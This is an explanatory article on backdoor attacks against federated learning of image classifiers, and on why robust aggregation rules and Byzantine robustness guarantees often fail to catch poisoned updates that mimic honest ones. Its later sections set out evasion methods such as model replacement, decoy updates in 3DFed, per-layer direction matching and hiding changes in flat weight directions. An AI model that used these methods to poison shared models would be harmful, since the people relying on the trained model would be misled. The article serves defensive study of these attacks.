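# Why robust aggregation often misses camouflaged backdoors in federated image classifiers

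## Federated training and what a backdoor does to it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the changes to that copy. A central server then combines the changes into a shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's keyboard Gboard, Apple's assistant Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank as users of the method. Since the records never leave their owners, the server cannot check what anyone trained on. A dishonest participant can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give a label the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier may label ordinary photographs as accurately as any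 other classifier but label every picture with a small white square in one corner as a bird.

Robust aggregation is a defence in which the server drops or shrinks changes that lie far from the rest when combining them, instead of averaging them all. Krum, trimmed mean and FLAME are three widely studied formulas for doing this. They stop many crude attacks but often miss camouflaged ones, in which the poisoned change matches the honest ones on the quantities the server checks.

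### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning and the algorithm that most later work starts from. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients (the participating devices or organisations) and sends each of them the current model.
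2. Each picked client trains that model on its own data, typically for a few passes.
3. Each client reports the result. The difference between the weights it ends with and the weights it received is its client update.
4. The server turns the updates of the round into one change to the shared model, using its aggregation rule, and the next round begins.

The standard aggregation rule, FedAvg, is a weighted average. Write $w_t$ for the model's weights at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of clients picked, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the weights client $k$ ends with, $n_k$ for the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ for the total over the picked clients. Then

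$$w_{t+1} \;=\; \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

Averaging models and averaging updates give the same result because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one. Much of the security literature gives every client the same weight, because a malicious client could otherwise overstate the size of its dataset to gain influence (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *BackFed*). Some servers also multiply the averaged update by a server learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that with a higher rate, a backdoor takes hold faster and also fades faster once the attack stops.

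McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate data and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random weights, but it fitted the full training set better than either network did when they started from the same weights. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of each round. The procedure doesn't guard against a client that sends a harmful update, and McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the practical issues they set aside.

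ResNet-18, the eighteen-layer image classifier used in many of the experiments, usually has about 11 million weights, and each client update contains one number per weight. The server can treat each update as a vector and measure its length (the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates), the distance or angle between two vectors, or the spread of the clients' values in any single coordinate. It computes all of these from the updates alone, without images or labels. FedAvg doesn't use any of them to judge an update. In a round with ten equally weighted clients, it adds a tenth of each vector to the model, however long the vector is.

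### Wrecking a model and planting a backdoor

A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything, through fault or malice. Papers on backdoors often use "Byzantine attack" more narrowly, to mean an attempt to ruin the model.

CIFAR-10, the standard test dataset, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. A malicious client can try to wreck a CIFAR-10 classifier by sending random numbers as its update, but if this works, the model misclassifies many ordinary images and its users can tell. To plant a backdoor, the client needs the model to keep working on other images. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), for example, the model classifies images normally except that it labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. The stripe is a natural feature of the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the image. Other triggers are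 artificial, such as a patch of altered pixels that the attacker adds to an image when using the backdoor.

The two kinds of attack affect accuracy very differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), ran fifteen attacks against seventeen defences and averaged the results over defences and settings. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% when the malicious clients sent random noise, and 69.7% under a simple patch backdoor. The backdoor worked on 74.2% of the images that carried the patch.

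A backdoor barely changes test accuracy because the test images carry no trigger. Even a trigger that occurs naturally in the data has little effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used green cars as a trigger and found 30 of them in CIFAR-10. A model that misclassified all 30 out of 60,000 images would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. A network with millions of weights can also learn one extra association alongside the ten ordinary classes, and the attacker has every reason to preserve accuracy on those classes.

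Better-disguised attacks also barely lower accuracy. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, tested two of them, CerP and 3DFed, against plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10. The backdoors worked on 93.7% and 96.8% of triggered images, while accuracy was 84.5% and 84.4%, compared with 85.3% without attackers. (The attack-free run used the filter proposed in *MARS*, but the filter rejected no clients, so the comparison is fair.) A drop of less than one point is hard to notice even for someone who has the attack-free figure, and a server under attack doesn't have it. A figure from the literature can't replace it, because accuracy varies too much with the training set-up. Dao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without attackers, under other settings, and got 74.0%, a difference about ten times as large as the drop from the backdoors.

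### How experiments keep score

Researchers evaluate the final model on two measures. Main-task accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model gives the attacker's label. Researchers can compute the ASR because they chose the trigger, but a server in real use can't because it doesn't know the trigger.

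Papers calculate the attack success rate (ASR) in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal when the ASR is low. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, leave out test images that already belong to the attacker's target class, while Wan and colleagues keep them in. Suppose the target label is "bird" and the test set has 1,000 images of each of ten classes. A model with no backdoor classifies 85% of each class correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels. It labels 850 of the 1,000 birds and 150 of the 9,000 other images "bird". The ASR is then 10% (1,000 of 10,000) if birds are included and 1.7% (150 of 9,000) if they aren't.

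If the ASR counts triggered images of the target class, a value near 10% with ten classes can mean that there is no backdoor at all. Wan and colleagues measured 9.3% with no attackers. If the ASR excludes those images, the same 10% would mean that the trigger has some effect. The 0.0% that Dao and colleagues report for one defence almost certainly excludes them, since otherwise the model would have to misclassify every triggered image of the target class. The choice hardly matters for successful attacks, because 95% under one convention is about 95% under the other.

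The ASR also changes from round to round, so Dao and colleagues report its average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, its peak, and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds the ASR stays above 50% after the attack ends. A defence can look good on one of these measures and bad on another.

Defences that reject whole updates are also scored on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned updates that the filter rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it rejects. In a round with four poisoned and sixteen honest updates, a filter that rejects all four poisoned ones and five honest ones has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 31%. Wan and colleagues measure false positives in rounds that always contain attackers, while Dao and colleagues measure them in rounds without any, so their false positive rates aren't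 directly comparable.

A defense risks flagging honest clients as attackers because their data differ. One person photographs mostly dogs and another mostly cars. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples are drawn at random from the same pool, and non-IID otherwise. McMahan and colleagues treat non-IID data as a defining property of the federated setting. Training on different data moves clients' copies of the model in different directions, so honest updates are spread out even without an attacker.

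Experimenters usually imitate this by drawing each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Its parameter, alpha, sets how uneven the mixes are. With ten classes, a client's share of any one class averages 10%, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{10\alpha + 1}} .$$

That comes to about 1 percentage point at alpha = 100, where all clients have similar data, 9 points at 0.9, 12 points at 0.5, and 17 points at 0.2, where many clients have almost no images from several classes. Dao and colleagues found the last three alpha values in use across the backdoor literature, so two papers' "non-IID" experiments may have been run under quite different conditions.

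### Who the attacker is and what the server sees

Papers differ most in how many clients they assume the attacker controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that work on attacks often assumes up to 25% of all clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. They consider around 0.01% to 0.1% realistic for systems of that size. They think tampering with updates is unlikely in systems that join up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, because the clients sign contracts and professionals maintain their software. Their experiments test attacks that lower accuracy, so their reassuring results may not apply to backdoors.

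Image experiments typically simulate 100 clients and give the attacker 10 or 20 of them. The difficulty for an aggregation rule depends on how many of the attacker's clients are selected in a given round. Dao and colleagues give the attacker 10 clients of 100 and sample 10 per round at random, so about one round in three contains no poisoned update. Wan and colleagues guarantee the attacker 4 places out of 20 in every round, which is a considerably harder test. *FAROS* (2026), a recent defence proposal, assumes an honest majority among the clients picked each round, as most work in the area does. Wan and colleagues drop that assumption and test their method with as many as 95% of the clients malicious.

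A data-poisoning attacker can only tamper with the images and labels on the client, which then trains with its ordinary software. A model-poisoning attacker also controls the training and can alter the weights before sending them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume a model-poisoning attacker. So does *FAROS*, whose attacker can freely change its own data and training but cannot access other clients' data or control the server.

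Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker doesn't know which aggregation rule the server uses. An adaptive attacker, who knows the rule and adjusts to it, is a harder test of a defence.

The server receives the clients' updates but not their images, and it has no information about the trigger or the attacker's target label. Dao and colleagues also assume that it has no clean images of its own for testing. To protect clients' privacy, some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server cannot check individual updates for anomalies under such a protocol. Rules that compare clients' updates, such as Krum, therefore require either access to each update or a more elaborate protocol that compares them under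 encryption.

### The 2018 result

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how vulnerable FedAvg is. Their attack, model replacement, works because averaging doesn't limit the size of any one update, so a client that sends a sufficiently enlarged update can move the shared model wherever it chooses. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client in one round brought the backdoor to almost 100% success without hurting main-task accuracy, though the backdoor then gradually faded. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious participants were enough for 50% success, whereas poisoning the data alone took 400. Eight in 80,000 is 0.01%, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic.

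The attack's weakness is that its update is far longer than other clients' updates. When Dao and colleagues repeated a one-round attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.4% under FedAvg and 0.0% when the server clipped the updates, shrinking any that exceeded a set length to that length. A drop in accuracy can also reveal the attack. In Wan and colleagues' tests, with four attackers in every round, model replacement lowered accuracy by about seven points. Researchers now call poisoning in one round with enlarged updates a single-shot attack. Multi-shot attacks, in which malicious clients send updates of ordinary size over many rounds, are harder to defend against.

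## What Byzantine robustness guarantees and what it leaves open

Model replacement exploits a weakness that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues had already proved in general form in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). A single Byzantine client that knows what the others will send can dictate the output of any rule that adds up the clients' vectors with fixed non-zero weights, so reweighting the average doesn't help. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum as a replacement for averaging and formally defined what a safe rule must achieve.

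That definition and its successors all concern the model's average performance on honest clients' data. None of them mentions triggered images.

### The first definition

Blanchard and colleagues study a simple form of distributed training. In each round, every honest client uses a random sample of data to estimate the gradient, the vector pointing in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. The server combines the estimates and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction. All honest clients draw from the same data, so their estimates are independent copies of one random vector $G$ whose mean is the true gradient $g$.

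Write $n$ for the number of clients in a round and $f$ for the number of Byzantine ones, whose vectors can depend on the honest ones. Let $F$ be the output of the aggregation rule, and let $\alpha$ be an angle of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. The rule is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if, whichever $f$ clients are Byzantine,

$$\text{(i)}\quad \langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \;>\; 0,$$

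$$\text{(ii)}\quad \text{for } r = 2,3,4,\;\; \mathbb{E}\|F\|^r \text{ is at most a linear combination of terms } \mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_{n-1}} \text{ with } r_1+\dots+r_{n-1}=r.$$

Condition (i) means that the output must, on average, point at least partly along the true gradient. With $\alpha$ = 30 degrees, for example, the average output's component along $g$ must be at least half as long as $g$. Condition (ii) keeps the size of the output in proportion to the size of honest vectors, so a client can't move the model far with one enormous vector.

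Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions about the loss, a rule with this property brings the model to a region where the loss is almost flat. Krum has the property if a large enough majority of clients are honest and their gradient estimates are accurate enough. Near the end of training, the gradient shrinks while the sampling noise remains, so the accuracy condition fails and Byzantine clients can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

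Even when condition (i) holds, it constrains only the component of the output along $g$. Suppose that $g = (1, 0)$ and the output averages $(0.6, 0.6)$. This satisfies the condition at 30 degrees, and the loss falls. But the model also moves by 0.6 in the second coordinate, where the honest gradient is zero. Condition (ii) limits the size of this sideways movement but not its direction.

### Staying close to the honest average

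Later definitions drop the angle and measure the distance from the output to the average of the honest vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) allows an error of up to a fixed multiple of the largest distance between any two honest vectors. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use the variance of the honest vectors instead, which one unusual honest client inflates much less. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them with average $\bar{x}_S$,

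$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

The bound must hold for every set $S$ because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ means a better rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition the currently accepted notion of robustness and refines it by defining a rule's coefficient as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the bound holds.

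No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. In a round with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, this minimum is 4/12, or one third. The honest spread is the root-mean-square distance of honest updates from their average. Since the bound on the output's distance from that average is $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times the spread, even the best possible rule can only guarantee a distance of at most about 58% of the spread, in any direction.

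Allouah and colleagues then show what this closeness does for the trained model. Let $\mathcal{L}_H$ be the average training loss of the honest clients, $\theta_0$ the starting model, $\hat\theta$ the final one and $T$ the number of rounds. Let $G^2$ (no relation to the random vector above) be an upper limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, $L$ a constant that limits how quickly the gradient changes, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible value of the loss. Then

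$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}.$$

The second term approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, but the first remains. With $\kappa$ at one third, the first term is $1.33\,G^2$, so the theorem allows the average gradient to keep a norm larger than the typical difference between one honest client's gradient and the average. This is a weak guarantee for a setting that is common in backdoor experiments. The theorem also assumes that each honest client sends the exact gradient on all its data, whereas federated clients usually take many training steps before sending an update.

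### Why a low loss doesn't rule out a backdoor

The theorem says that the final model is nearly a resting point of $\mathcal{L}_H$, a place where small changes to the weights barely change the honest clients' average loss. A backdoored model can be such a place. Suppose that a share $p$ of the honest clients' images carry the trigger, with their correct labels. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_H = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}} .$$

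If the trigger is an artificial patch that only the attacker uses, $p$ is zero and the second term disappears. Two models that give the same outputs on ordinary images then have the same honest loss, even if one labels every patched image "bird".

Even when a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally, the average honest loss changes little. Green cars make up a fraction $p$ = 0.0005 of the images in CIFAR-10. The usual loss for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. Suppose a backdoor raises this loss on green cars from 0.1, where that probability is about 90%, to 8, where it is 0.03%. The average honest loss rises by only 0.004.

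A Byzantine robustness guarantee can hold in full even when a client plants a backdoor. That client is Byzantine, so the bound on the aggregate applies to whatever it sends, and the model still does well on the honest data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes backdoors as a challenging and open problem, and focuses on the model's overall accuracy, "not on any subproblem".

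### Flat directions of the loss

A backdoor needs some change to the weights. Whether honest clients undo that change in later rounds depends on how steeply their loss rises when the weights move in that direction.

The $(f,\kappa)$ bound limits the shift that malicious clients can cause in each round but not the total over rounds. For example, a model might have two weights that start at 0 and honest loss $w_1^2 + 0.0001\,w_2^2$, with the server taking steps of 0.1 times the gradient. If malicious clients shift both weights by an extra 0.1 in every round, the honest gradient pulls $w_1$ back more strongly the further it moves, so $w_1$ levels off at 0.5. At the same distance from 0, the pull on $w_2$ is 10,000 times weaker. After 100 rounds the shifts to $w_2$ add up to 10, and $w_2$ has moved by 9.99, which adds only 0.01 to the honest loss.

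*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo et al., 2022) analyses why defences fail in these conditions. It defines a $\gamma$-flat region as a connected set of weights around a minimum where the gradient along a chosen subset of directions has length at most $\gamma$. Successful image classifiers such as ResNet tend to have flat regions, which make them easier to train.

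Flatness helps the attacker in two ways. First, honest clients' updates barely oppose movement along flat directions. With 16 honest and 4 malicious clients of equal weight, plain averaging moves in the malicious clients' direction in a coordinate as soon as each of them sends more than $4\gamma$ there, which is small when $\gamma$ is small. Second, the malicious clients' loss also has flat directions, along which they can copy honest behaviour while losing little of the backdoor's effect. A poisoned update can therefore agree with honest ones in most coordinates and differ only in a few where honest values are close to zero.

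Wang and colleagues show how FLTrust, an aggregation rule for servers that hold a small trusted dataset, can fail. FLTrust computes a reference update on the trusted data, rescales every client's update to the same length, and weights each by its cosine similarity to the reference. Suppose the reference and an honest update are both $(0.2, 0.98)$, where the first coordinate is the flat one. A poisoned update of $(-0.71, 0.71)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.55, so FLTrust gives it a weight of 0.55. It then contributes −0.39 to the first coordinate against the honest +0.2, so the model moves the wrong way there, while the second coordinate looks normal. In their two-dimensional setting, they prove that such an update exists whenever the honest value in the flat coordinate is less than about 31% of the update's length.

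Taking the median of each coordinate has a different problem. Each client trains on a limited sample, so honest values near zero often have the wrong sign. Consider seven clients, two of them malicious and submitting negative values in a coordinate where honest values should be positive. If noise makes at least two of the five honest values negative, the median is also negative and moves the model the wrong way. With normally distributed noise, this happens in about 0.5% of rounds when the true value is twice the standard deviation of the noise, and in about 49% when it is half the standard deviation.

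Their CIFAR-10 experiment fits this account. It used an edge-case attack, in which the triggered images are ones that honest clients are unlikely to hold. If honest clients did hold such images with correct labels, their loss would rise as the model learned the backdoor, and their gradients would oppose it. Without the images, their loss stays flat. The attacker controlled 20% of the clients. The attack success rate was 71.7% under FedAvg, 57.4% under FLTrust and 51.2% under trimmed mean, which averages each coordinate after removing the extreme values. Main-task accuracy under the three methods differed by no more than two points.

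These scores alone don't prove that flatness was the cause. But Wang and colleagues' own rule uses the signs of the clients' values, which don't depend on how small the honest gradients are, and it reduced the ASR to 0.1%.

### The error floor when honest clients differ

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that all honest clients draw from the same data. Once clients' data differ, some error is unavoidable, whatever the rule.

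Suppose that for one coordinate of the model update, eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1, where a positive value pushes the model towards labelling as "bird" pictures that have a small white square in the corner. The two clients could be attackers planting a backdoor. They could also be honest birdwatchers whose photographs all come from an agency that stamps a white square on its pictures. Or they could be honest while two of the other eight are malicious and falsely send 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in each case, so it cannot tell from them which clients are malicious.

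| Malicious clients | Honest average | Honest variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The two that send 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of those that send 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

A rule that works only from these numbers must give the same output in all three cases. Compare the first two rows. The correct answers are 0.2 and 0, so any output is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. The same holds for other numbers. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients send $a$ and the rest send 0, the two answers are $\delta a$ and 0, and the larger of the two errors is at least $\delta a/2$. The honest variance in the first case is $\delta(1-\delta)a^2$, so

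$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2a^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{\delta}{4(1-\delta)}\times\text{honest variance}.$$

Karimireddy and colleagues extend this argument from a single average to all of training. They write $\zeta^2$ for the bound on the variance of honest clients' gradients (Allouah and colleagues' $G^2$). For any training algorithm, they construct clients for which the final squared gradient is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. Longer training can't reduce this lower bound because it doesn't reveal which clients are honest. Allouah and colleagues show that a rule whose $\kappa$ is of order $f/n$ matches the bound up to a constant.

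The last two rows of the table explain the minimum for $\kappa$. In the second row the honest variance is 0, so a robust rule must output exactly 0. If the third row is the true one, that output has an error of 0.25. The squared error, 0.0625, is one third of the variance, 0.1875, which matches $f/(n-2f)$ for $f=2$ and $n=10$. An output of 0 is the safest choice available, but the birdwatchers have no effect on it.

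Malicious clients can exploit the ambiguity without sending anything unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues tested a "mimic" attack, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client's update exactly. No filter can separate the copies from the original, so the copied client gains weight and the other honest clients lose it. On digit recognition with very different data across clients, Krum and the median lost far more accuracy under this attack than plain averaging did.

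Training can avoid this floor under narrow conditions. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all honest gradients vanish at the same weights. Clients then disagree less as training proceeds, so the attacker can shift the aggregate less in each round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training in this setting can reach the optimum if the variance of honest gradients is at most $B^2$ times the squared average gradient and $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With 20% malicious clients and $c = 1$, the root-mean-square difference between honest gradients and their average must be less than about 29% of the average's length, which is a demanding condition for non-IID clients.

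Even if the condition holds, the theorem concerns only the loss on honest clients' data. A large model has many sets of weights that minimise this loss, and some of them can contain a backdoor.

Robustness guarantees weaken under more realistic assumptions about how clients differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed limit on the variance between clients excludes even simple tasks such as least-squares regression. They let the limit grow with the average gradient and find that no algorithm can then tolerate every malicious fraction up to one half, the classical threshold.

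The permitted error grows with the differences between honest clients' updates, which is important for backdoors. If all those differences double, the aggregate may be twice as far from the honest average, so a poisoned update can shift it up to twice as far within the guarantee.

### What the rules were designed for

Robust aggregation rules arguably do their job. Blanchard and colleagues were concerned with crashed machines, computing errors and biased samples, as well as malicious clients trying to stop training from working. A robust rule provably withstands a single malicious client, which is enough to defeat plain averaging. The guarantee also has some value against crude backdoors such as model replacement, because a rule that stays within a fixed multiple of the honest spread can't follow one enormous update. On this view, the mistake is to assume that a guarantee about training also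 covers the model's behavior on every input.

The reply seems right to me as a defence of the theory, but it gives no guarantee against backdoors. Wang and colleagues tried to supply one. Their rule sets a coordinate to zero if too few clients agree on its sign, and otherwise uses the trimmed mean. They assume the attacker's target weights lie outside the region spanned by the honest clients' minima, and prove that, with some probability, training ends near that region. From this they derive a lower limit on the model's loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels, where a high loss means the backdoor doesn't work.

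The theorem addresses the right quantity, but it is hard to apply to a real network. The probability that its guarantee holds is a per-weight probability raised to the power of the number of weights. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per weight reduces the overall probability to about 0.002%. The bound on the loss also loosens with the square root of the number of weights, a factor of about 3,300 here.

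## What a camouflaged update looks like to the server

A server training a ResNet-18 can't rely on a proof that the model has no backdoor, so it has to judge client updates by what it can measure. Many papers call their attacks "stealthy", but the word has two meanings, and only one matters to an aggregation rule.

A poisoned update is camouflaged from an aggregation rule when it resembles honest updates. People may miss a trigger because it is a faint change spread over many pixels or a natural feature of the image, but this makes no difference to the server, which never receives the images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a racing stripe as a trigger, which required no change to the photograph, yet the update that planted it was far too long to pass for an honest one. The update that teaches the model an obvious trigger, such as a white square in the corner, can have an ordinary length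 and direction.

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and many papers report that this makes the attack harder to detect. Lian and colleagues compared split triggers with complete ones while keeping the attackers the same. None of the nineteen earlier studies they reviewed had done this. The aggregation defences they tested filtered both kinds of update alike.

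### How little a backdoor changes an update

Besides measuring lengths, distances and angles, the server can check whether some updates are too similar to each other, since clients planting the same backdoor have the same aim. Defences usually express the angle between two updates as a cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

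Suppose that an honest update differs from the honest average by a vector of length 1.0, because the client's images differ from other people's. A malicious client with similar images also trains a backdoor, which adds a perpendicular part of length 0.3. The total deviation is

$$\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.3^2} = 1.044 .$$

The backdoor part of the update is 30% as long as the honest deviation, but it makes the total deviation only 4% longer if the two are perpendicular. This assumption is reasonable because two unrelated directions in a space with 11 million dimensions are almost exactly at right angles. If the malicious client's own images are slightly more typical, so that they account for only 0.95 times the honest deviation, the total is 0.996 times the honest deviation, and the poisoned update is closer to the average than the honest one.

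The other measurements change even less. The table assumes that the clients' own deviations are perpendicular to one another and that all malicious clients add the same backdoor part.

| Measurement | Honest update | Poisoned update |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the honest average | 1.000 | 1.044 |
| Distance to an honest update | 1.414 | 1.446 |
| Cosine with an honest update | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine with another update of the same kind | 0 | 0.08 |

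The cosines here compare deviations from the average. Clipping doesn't help much either. If the average is close to zero and the server clips updates at length 1.0, the poisoned update shrinks by 4% and its backdoor part is still 0.287.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, rank backdoors by a similar quantity. With $H$ for the honest clients, $M$ for the malicious ones and $\Delta_k$ for client $k$'s update, they measure

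$$D = \Big\|\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\Delta_k\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k\in M}\Delta_k\Big] \Big\| .$$

In the example, $D$ is 0.3 because the deviations due to each client's own images average out within each group. The server can't compute $D$, since it doesn't know which clients belong to which group. It only has the individual updates, where a shift of 0.3 is hard to detect among deviations of 1.0.

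Fenaux and colleagues conclude that any filter that accepts at least one update will also accept a poisoned update with a small enough $D$. This is almost true by definition, because an update identical to an honest one would get through. The attack works only if a shift small enough to pass is also large enough to plant a backdoor, and their experiments suggest that it often is. Attackers who knew the honest updates and the server's exact rule broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20. Real attackers know less, so these results describe the worst case.

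Some of this dilution happens without deliberate effort by the attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) points out that the weights important for ordinary accuracy usually have large values and dominate an update's length. A malicious client also needs those weights to keep the model accurate. As training converges, all updates become short, so an attacker has little room to enlarge one unnoticed. Dao and colleagues similarly explain that trimmed mean and the median fail against multi-shot attacks because only a small share of the malicious clients' training images carry the trigger, so the poisoned updates differ only subtly from benign ones.

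### Four attackers among 20 clients

Wan and colleagues measured these quantities for 20 clients, of which 16 were honest and four used the 3DFed attack. The poisoned updates were no longer than the honest ones, and could even be shorter. The researchers then projected all the updates onto two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The poisoned updates fell among the honest ones. The cosines didn't separate them either:

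| Pair of updates | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and honest | about −0.08 | 95° |
| Poisoned and poisoned | about −0.08 | 95° |
| Honest clients 5 and 19 | −0.54 | 123° |
| Honest clients 15 and 17 | 0.77 | 40° |

A rule that rejects updates pointing away from the rest would be more likely to reject client 5 or client 19 than any of the attackers. Flagging clients for being too similar would single out clients 15 and 17, who are honest.

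The measurements cover only one attack, and the two honest pairs show how far honest clients can differ, not how much they typically do. Overlap in two dimensions doesn't show that the updates overlap in the other 11 million. The poisoned updates' cosines all lie close to −0.08, while those between honest clients range widely. A rule based on the spread of each client's cosines might catch the poisoned updates, at least until attackers adjusted to it.

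Wan and colleagues conclude that statistics such as an update's length, distance and angle are "loosely coupled with backdoor attacks". These statistics describe how an update compares with other updates. None of them depends on how the model labels an image with a trigger, so an attacker can match the values of honest updates on all of them and keep the backdoor. Wan and colleagues use this conclusion to motivate their own defence, but their measurements support the conclusion whether or not that defence works.

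Much of the camouflage comes from differences between honest clients. Xu and colleagues tested two measurements of direction on CIFAR-10 against a plain patch backdoor, with 20% of the clients malicious and no special effort to disguise their updates. One is the cosine between an update and the current shared model. The other is the share of an update's largest coordinates whose signs agree with the majority of clients. When all clients had similar data, a filter using either measurement alone kept the attack success rate below 4%. With non-IID data (alpha = 0.5), the rate rose to 77.6% with the cosine filter and 94.1% with the sign filter.

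Using both measurements reduced the rate to 47.0%, and clipping the accepted updates as well reduced it to 1.7%. The second drop suggests that some poisoned updates were still unusually long, which an attacker trying to match honest lengths would avoid.

### Ways of hiding an update

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) sorts poisoned models by direction and length. Some point in a clearly different direction from the other models, typically because the client trained heavily on triggered images. Others point in an ordinary direction but are very long, as in model replacement. The rest are close to honest models in both direction and length. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no filter is guaranteed to catch these, since the attacker controls both.

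Huang and Yang (2026) distinguish mimicry from concealment in *TASER*, a defence for drones that train a model together without a central server. An attacker who uses mimicry keeps the whole update close to honest ones, for example in length and angle. CerP does this by limiting the distance to honest updates, and a related attack, DarkFed, limits the difference in cosine. A more recent attack matches the honest direction separately in each layer of the network, so comparing layers doesn't expose it either.

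Some attackers hide the backdoor in weights that have little effect on ordinary accuracy and that honest clients rarely change. The change can then be small, and honest training is slow to overwrite it, as with a shift along a flat direction of the loss. Other attacks concentrate the backdoor in a few layers. An unusual change in one layer can go undetected in a measurement of the whole network because the other layers contribute so much ordinary variation.

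Several malicious clients can also divide up the work. Lian and colleagues describe an attack that shortens each malicious client's update while keeping their sum the same, so the average moves just as far but no single update stands out. In 3DFed, some malicious clients submit conspicuous decoy updates for the server to reject, which makes the updates carrying the backdoor look normal by comparison. This works against rules that look for the worst outliers, because the decoys change what counts as an outlier.

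Hiding an update from one measurement may make it easier to detect with another. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) measured the share of poisoned updates that each of several scores flagged. Some scores compared features such as the length of the change in each layer, within the round or with past rounds. These flagged every 3DFed update and at least 99.5% of the updates from two attacks that conceal the backdoor in selected weights or layers, but at most 1.8% of updates from the attack that matches honest directions layer by layer.

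A score based on slow drift in the singular values of a client's successive updates caught 89.0% of those but none of the 3DFed updates. Singular values show whether a layer's change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. Together with Wan and colleagues' measurements, this suggests that 3DFed is hidden only from the coarse measurements of a whole update.

These results are encouraging for defenders, but the server had the advantage of starting with a record of 50 attack-free rounds, and Subramanian and colleagues haven't yet tested an attacker who optimises directly against the drift score. It is therefore still unclear whether an attacker could suppress all the traces at once and still have a working backdoor.

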